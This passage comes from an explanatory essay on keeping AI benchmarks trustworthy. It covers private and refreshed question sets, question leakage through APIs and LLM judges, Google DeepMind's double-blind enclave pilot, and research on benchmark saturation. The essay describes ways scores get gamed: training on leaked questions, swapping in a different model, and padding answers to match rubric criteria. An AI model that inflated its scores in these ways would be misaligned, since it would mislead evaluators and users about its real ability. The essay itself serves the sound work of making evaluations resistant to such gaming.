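Poor criteria are the hardest flaw for BenchJack to find, because the grader is working as intended. An answer that satisfies a mistaken criterion earns its points without any trick, and a rubric full of such criteria can pass every check of isolation and permissions. BenchJack also looks only for undeserved passes, so it would miss the working patches that SWE-bench Verified's tests reject. FrontierCode checks its rubrics for both undeserved passes and undeserved failures, but this requires someone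 who knows what a good solution looks like.

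## Hidden questions and double-blind tests

Even a perfectly secure grader can't stop a model from recalling memorised answers. The most common defence is to keep the test secret. How well this works depends on how the owner keeps the questions secret and who sees them during the test.

### Private, twin and refreshed questions

The simplest approach is to publish none of the questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this in its tests of face recognition software. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and colleagues reports that NIST ran every company's program on the same hidden data and often kept the data secret afterward. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* now offers voluntary tests of AI models on hidden data.

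A benchmark's owner can instead publish some questions and keep a matching set private, much as Scale AI did with PRBench. Suppose a new model scores 75% on the public questions and 62% on the private ones, while models that predate the benchmark average 50% and 47%. The private questions seem to be about 3 points harder, so memorisation might explain the remaining 10 points of the new model's gap. With 500 questions in each set, chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 points.

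Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, splits its test data in two to deal with repeated submissions. Competitors see their scores on one set while they develop a model, but the final ranking is based on a hidden set, so merely tuning a model to the visible scores gains them little.

Other benchmarks, such as LiveBench, replace their questions on a schedule, because a model can't have trained on a question written after its training ended. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. The sample is small and the recent problems may have been harder, but memorisation is the most likely explanation for such a large gap.

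Replacing questions makes scores from different months hard to compare, unless the owner tests the older models again. It also takes a lot of work for rubric benchmarks. FrontierCode's maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, so replacing 50 tasks would take more than 2,000 hours. Some mathematics benchmarks could generate new questions from templates, but a new legal problem usually needs a new rubric as well.

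| Way to raise a score | Fully private set | Public set with a private twin | Questions replaced on a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the questions | Prevented unless they leak | Possible on the public set, but the twin can reveal it | Prevented for models trained before the questions existed |
| Finding the questions online during the test | Prevented unless they leak | Possible only on the public set | Prevented until someone posts them |
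| Tuning to the scores from repeated submissions | Possible | Limited if only the twin decides the ranking | Limited, because the questions change |
| Publishing only the best of many versions | Possible | Possible | Possible, but the luck disappears in the next round |
| Training on similar tasks, or fooling the grader | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### Questions on the developer's servers

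The first test of a proprietary model on a private question set usually gives the developer a copy of every question, so the set is no longer fully private. Developers rarely share a proprietary model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, with outsiders. An evaluator therefore normally sends each question to the developer's servers through an API, the connection that customers' programs use. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the US college admission test, whose takers can remember only a little of what they saw.

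The developer doesn't receive the answer key, but it could pay experts or use a stronger model to answer the questions. The risk also grows with use, because ranking models from eight companies usually means sending the questions to all eight.

Evaluators have relied on contracts and "zero-logging" arrangements, in which the developer agrees not to store the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that such measures have long kept outside prompts confidential at Google. But the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply, and even an honest developer could leak questions into its training data by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

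The problem disappears if the evaluator can run the model on its own computers, as it can with any open-weight model. This almost never happens with proprietary models. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

Rubric benchmarks can leak in a second way, through the judge. If the LLM judge runs on an AI company's servers, the evaluator sends that company the criteria along with the answers. PRBench's judge, for example, is OpenAI's o4-mini. The criteria may be more useful to a developer than the questions, since a medical model's score tripled in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments when it could read the criteria. A benchmark's owner can avoid this by running a downloadable judge, such as ProfBench's GPT-OSS-120B, on its own machines.

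### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of "double-blind" evaluation, in which the developer doesn't see the questions and the evaluator doesn't see the weights. The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model, with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts on it, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides.

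The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff graded the model's replies. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a closed-off environment protected by the hardware, on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. The enclave encrypts everything in its memory with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end, so even someone who controls the building and the machine should find only scrambled data.

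The enclave also produces a fingerprint, called a hash, of the software it is running and signs it with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. Any change to the software would change the hash.

This protects both sides from the owner of the machine but not from each other's code. The developer's program could copy the prompts and send them out, or the evaluator's program could do the same with the weights. PySyft therefore runs code only after both sides have approved it. Either side can black out part of its code, and a companion tool then confirms that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list. The approved functions are basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data anywhere.

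Trask and colleagues describe the whole procedure as follows:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and any scoring code.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks for the signed fingerprint and compares it with the software it expects.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, the sides exchange mock versions of the model or the questions to practise with.
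5. Each side uploads its files and code over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, with any secret parts blacked out, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them. The host then shuts it down.

An earlier trial was much less realistic. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a test with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in which GPT-2, an open-source model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own model. The test data were five rows from a public biology dataset, so neither side had anything confidential to protect.

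### What the pilot cost and what it leaves to trust

Trask and colleagues do not publish the pilot's price or the model's scores. They put the extra computing at under 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not their own measurements. *TRUCE*, a 2024 paper on a similar system, also reported negligible overhead with this kind of hardware. The main burden in the pilot was staff time for legal agreements and code review.

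An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not work together against them. In this pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model under test. Its services signed and verified the report that contained the fingerprint. AVERI and Singapore's institute therefore relied on the chip makers, Intel and NVIDIA, and partly on Google itself, to protect them from Google.

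There were two further gaps. First, some of the code that runs Gemini is proprietary, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work. AVERI could not inspect all of this code, and the approved list did not cover it. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. Second, the enclave's operating system is open source, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy to confirm that the published fingerprint matches the published code.

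The pilot still required trust in Google. But it made accidental leaks, which are probably the more common problem, much less likely because the prompts never went through the ordinary API. Using another company's cloud would be much safer, since Google would then need help from both that company and a chip maker to access the prompts.

It is also unclear whether the method will work for the largest models or for agents. A small model fits on one chip, but the largest need many, and Trask and colleagues name running models across several chips as their next step. Tests of agents may be harder still, because an agent that searches the web has to send data out of the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes letting evaluators see a model's inner workings without revealing the weights, but nobody has yet built or tested that part of the design.

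Even a perfect enclave would stop only one kind of gaming. A developer could still load a different model from the one it sells, as Meta in effect did on Chatbot Arena, and the evaluator could not tell from the fingerprint alone. It could also submit the best of many versions or train on similar tasks.

### Whether private benchmarks last longer

If leaked questions are a major reason that scores rise, private benchmarks should stay difficult for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper for the ICML conference, tested this on 60 text benchmarks, most of which large AI companies use in their reports. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and the top score is close to the highest achievable. To measure this, they use the best and fifth-best scores:

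*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = *e*^(−*R*²)

The index is near 1 when the top five scores are within the margin of error of each other and near 0 when they are far apart. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The paper's standard error is 3.4 points, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high.

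Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. They also found no meaningful difference between multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, which is mildly encouraging for rubric benchmarks like PRBench.

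The result on secrecy rests on very few cases. The analysis includes eight private benchmarks in one version and only four in another, so the labels or the choice of benchmarks must have changed in between. Both versions reach the same conclusion, but four benchmarks could hardly have supported any other. If private benchmarks saturated at the overall rate of 29 in 60, there would still be a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated, so even that result would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps.

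The index also can't show directly that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones, because it measures how close the top scores are on one date, not how quickly they got there. It depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the standard error. To keep large tests from dominating, they treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so MATH-500 counts as about 22 problems. With the usual formula, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which is low on the paper's scale. MATH-500 is surely saturated anyway, since the best model missed only four problems, but in less extreme cases the choice of formula could determine whether a benchmark counts as saturated.

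LiveBench, whose owners regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, although the best models score only about 79%. By the paper's definition, it has stagnated rather than saturated, because scores still have plenty of room to improve. Its top models may be about equally good.

A larger difficulty is that real progress also saturates a test. Suppose a public and a private benchmark are equally hard, and leaked questions add 5 points to every score on the public one. If models improve from 50% to 95% within two years, both benchmarks will become useless at nearly the same time, even though the private one gave accurate scores throughout. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral and say that it can mean models have mastered the task. Their finding is good evidence against relying on secrecy to keep a benchmark useful for many years, but it is almost no evidence about whether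 secrecy keeps scores accurate. Comparing scores on a public set and its private twin tests that much more directly.

### Rankings when scores are unreliable

Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable. According to Quanta Magazine, he has called them "the mistake that made machine learning" and studied why they drove progress despite their faults.

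One plausible reason is that researchers mostly need to know which of two models is better, and a ranking can be right even if every score is wrong. If leaked questions add 10 points to every model's score, the order stays the same. When FrontierCode changed to version 2.0, all eight models scored lower, but only Cognition's own SWE-2 moved more than one place in the ranking. A company looking for the best coding model would have picked Claude Opus 5.5 from either version, but it would have been wrong to treat that model's old score as a forecast of how it would do on larger projects.

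Rankings become unreliable when some models gain more than others from training on the test questions. A private benchmark that has leaked to a single company could therefore be worse for ranking models than a public one. Every developer can train on a public benchmark, but only that company benefits from the leak, and its rivals don't know about it.

### Checking a test that nobody can see

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding a benchmark's faults. People could examine the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified and the overlapping criteria in PRBench because both benchmarks were public. Truong and colleagues add that a company with a private benchmark may also sell services to the developers it ranks, and could shape the test to favor those developers. If two private leaderboards rank models differently, readers cannot tell which is right.

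Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including the questions, answer key and scoring thresholds. They would make its design public, including what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They model this on the SAT, whose owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards keep both the content and much of the design private, while Stanford University's HELM publishes both, which leaves it open to contamination.

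This is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough for rubric benchmarks. The published design of SWE-bench Verified didn't show that one test required a function named `get_annotation`; somebody had to read the test to find that out. A private rubric can contain the same kind of fault, so an independent person needs to see at least a sample of the criteria and the graded answers. Publishing retired tasks would help too. The owner could also publish a fingerprint of the full question set before testing begins, so that nobody could quietly drop the questions on which a favoured model did badly.

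Another compromise is to reveal the criteria but not how much each is worth. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model in which an employer tells a worker that one of two sets of weights will decide the reward, without saying which. The worker then has to spread effort over several goals. This can work better than any fully open scheme if the worker is cautious and knows more than the employer about which goals come easily. A rubric with hidden weights would let outsiders dispute every criterion but prevent developers from concentrating on the ones worth the most points. But it would do little against padding, because an answer written to address every criterion does well under any set of positive weights.
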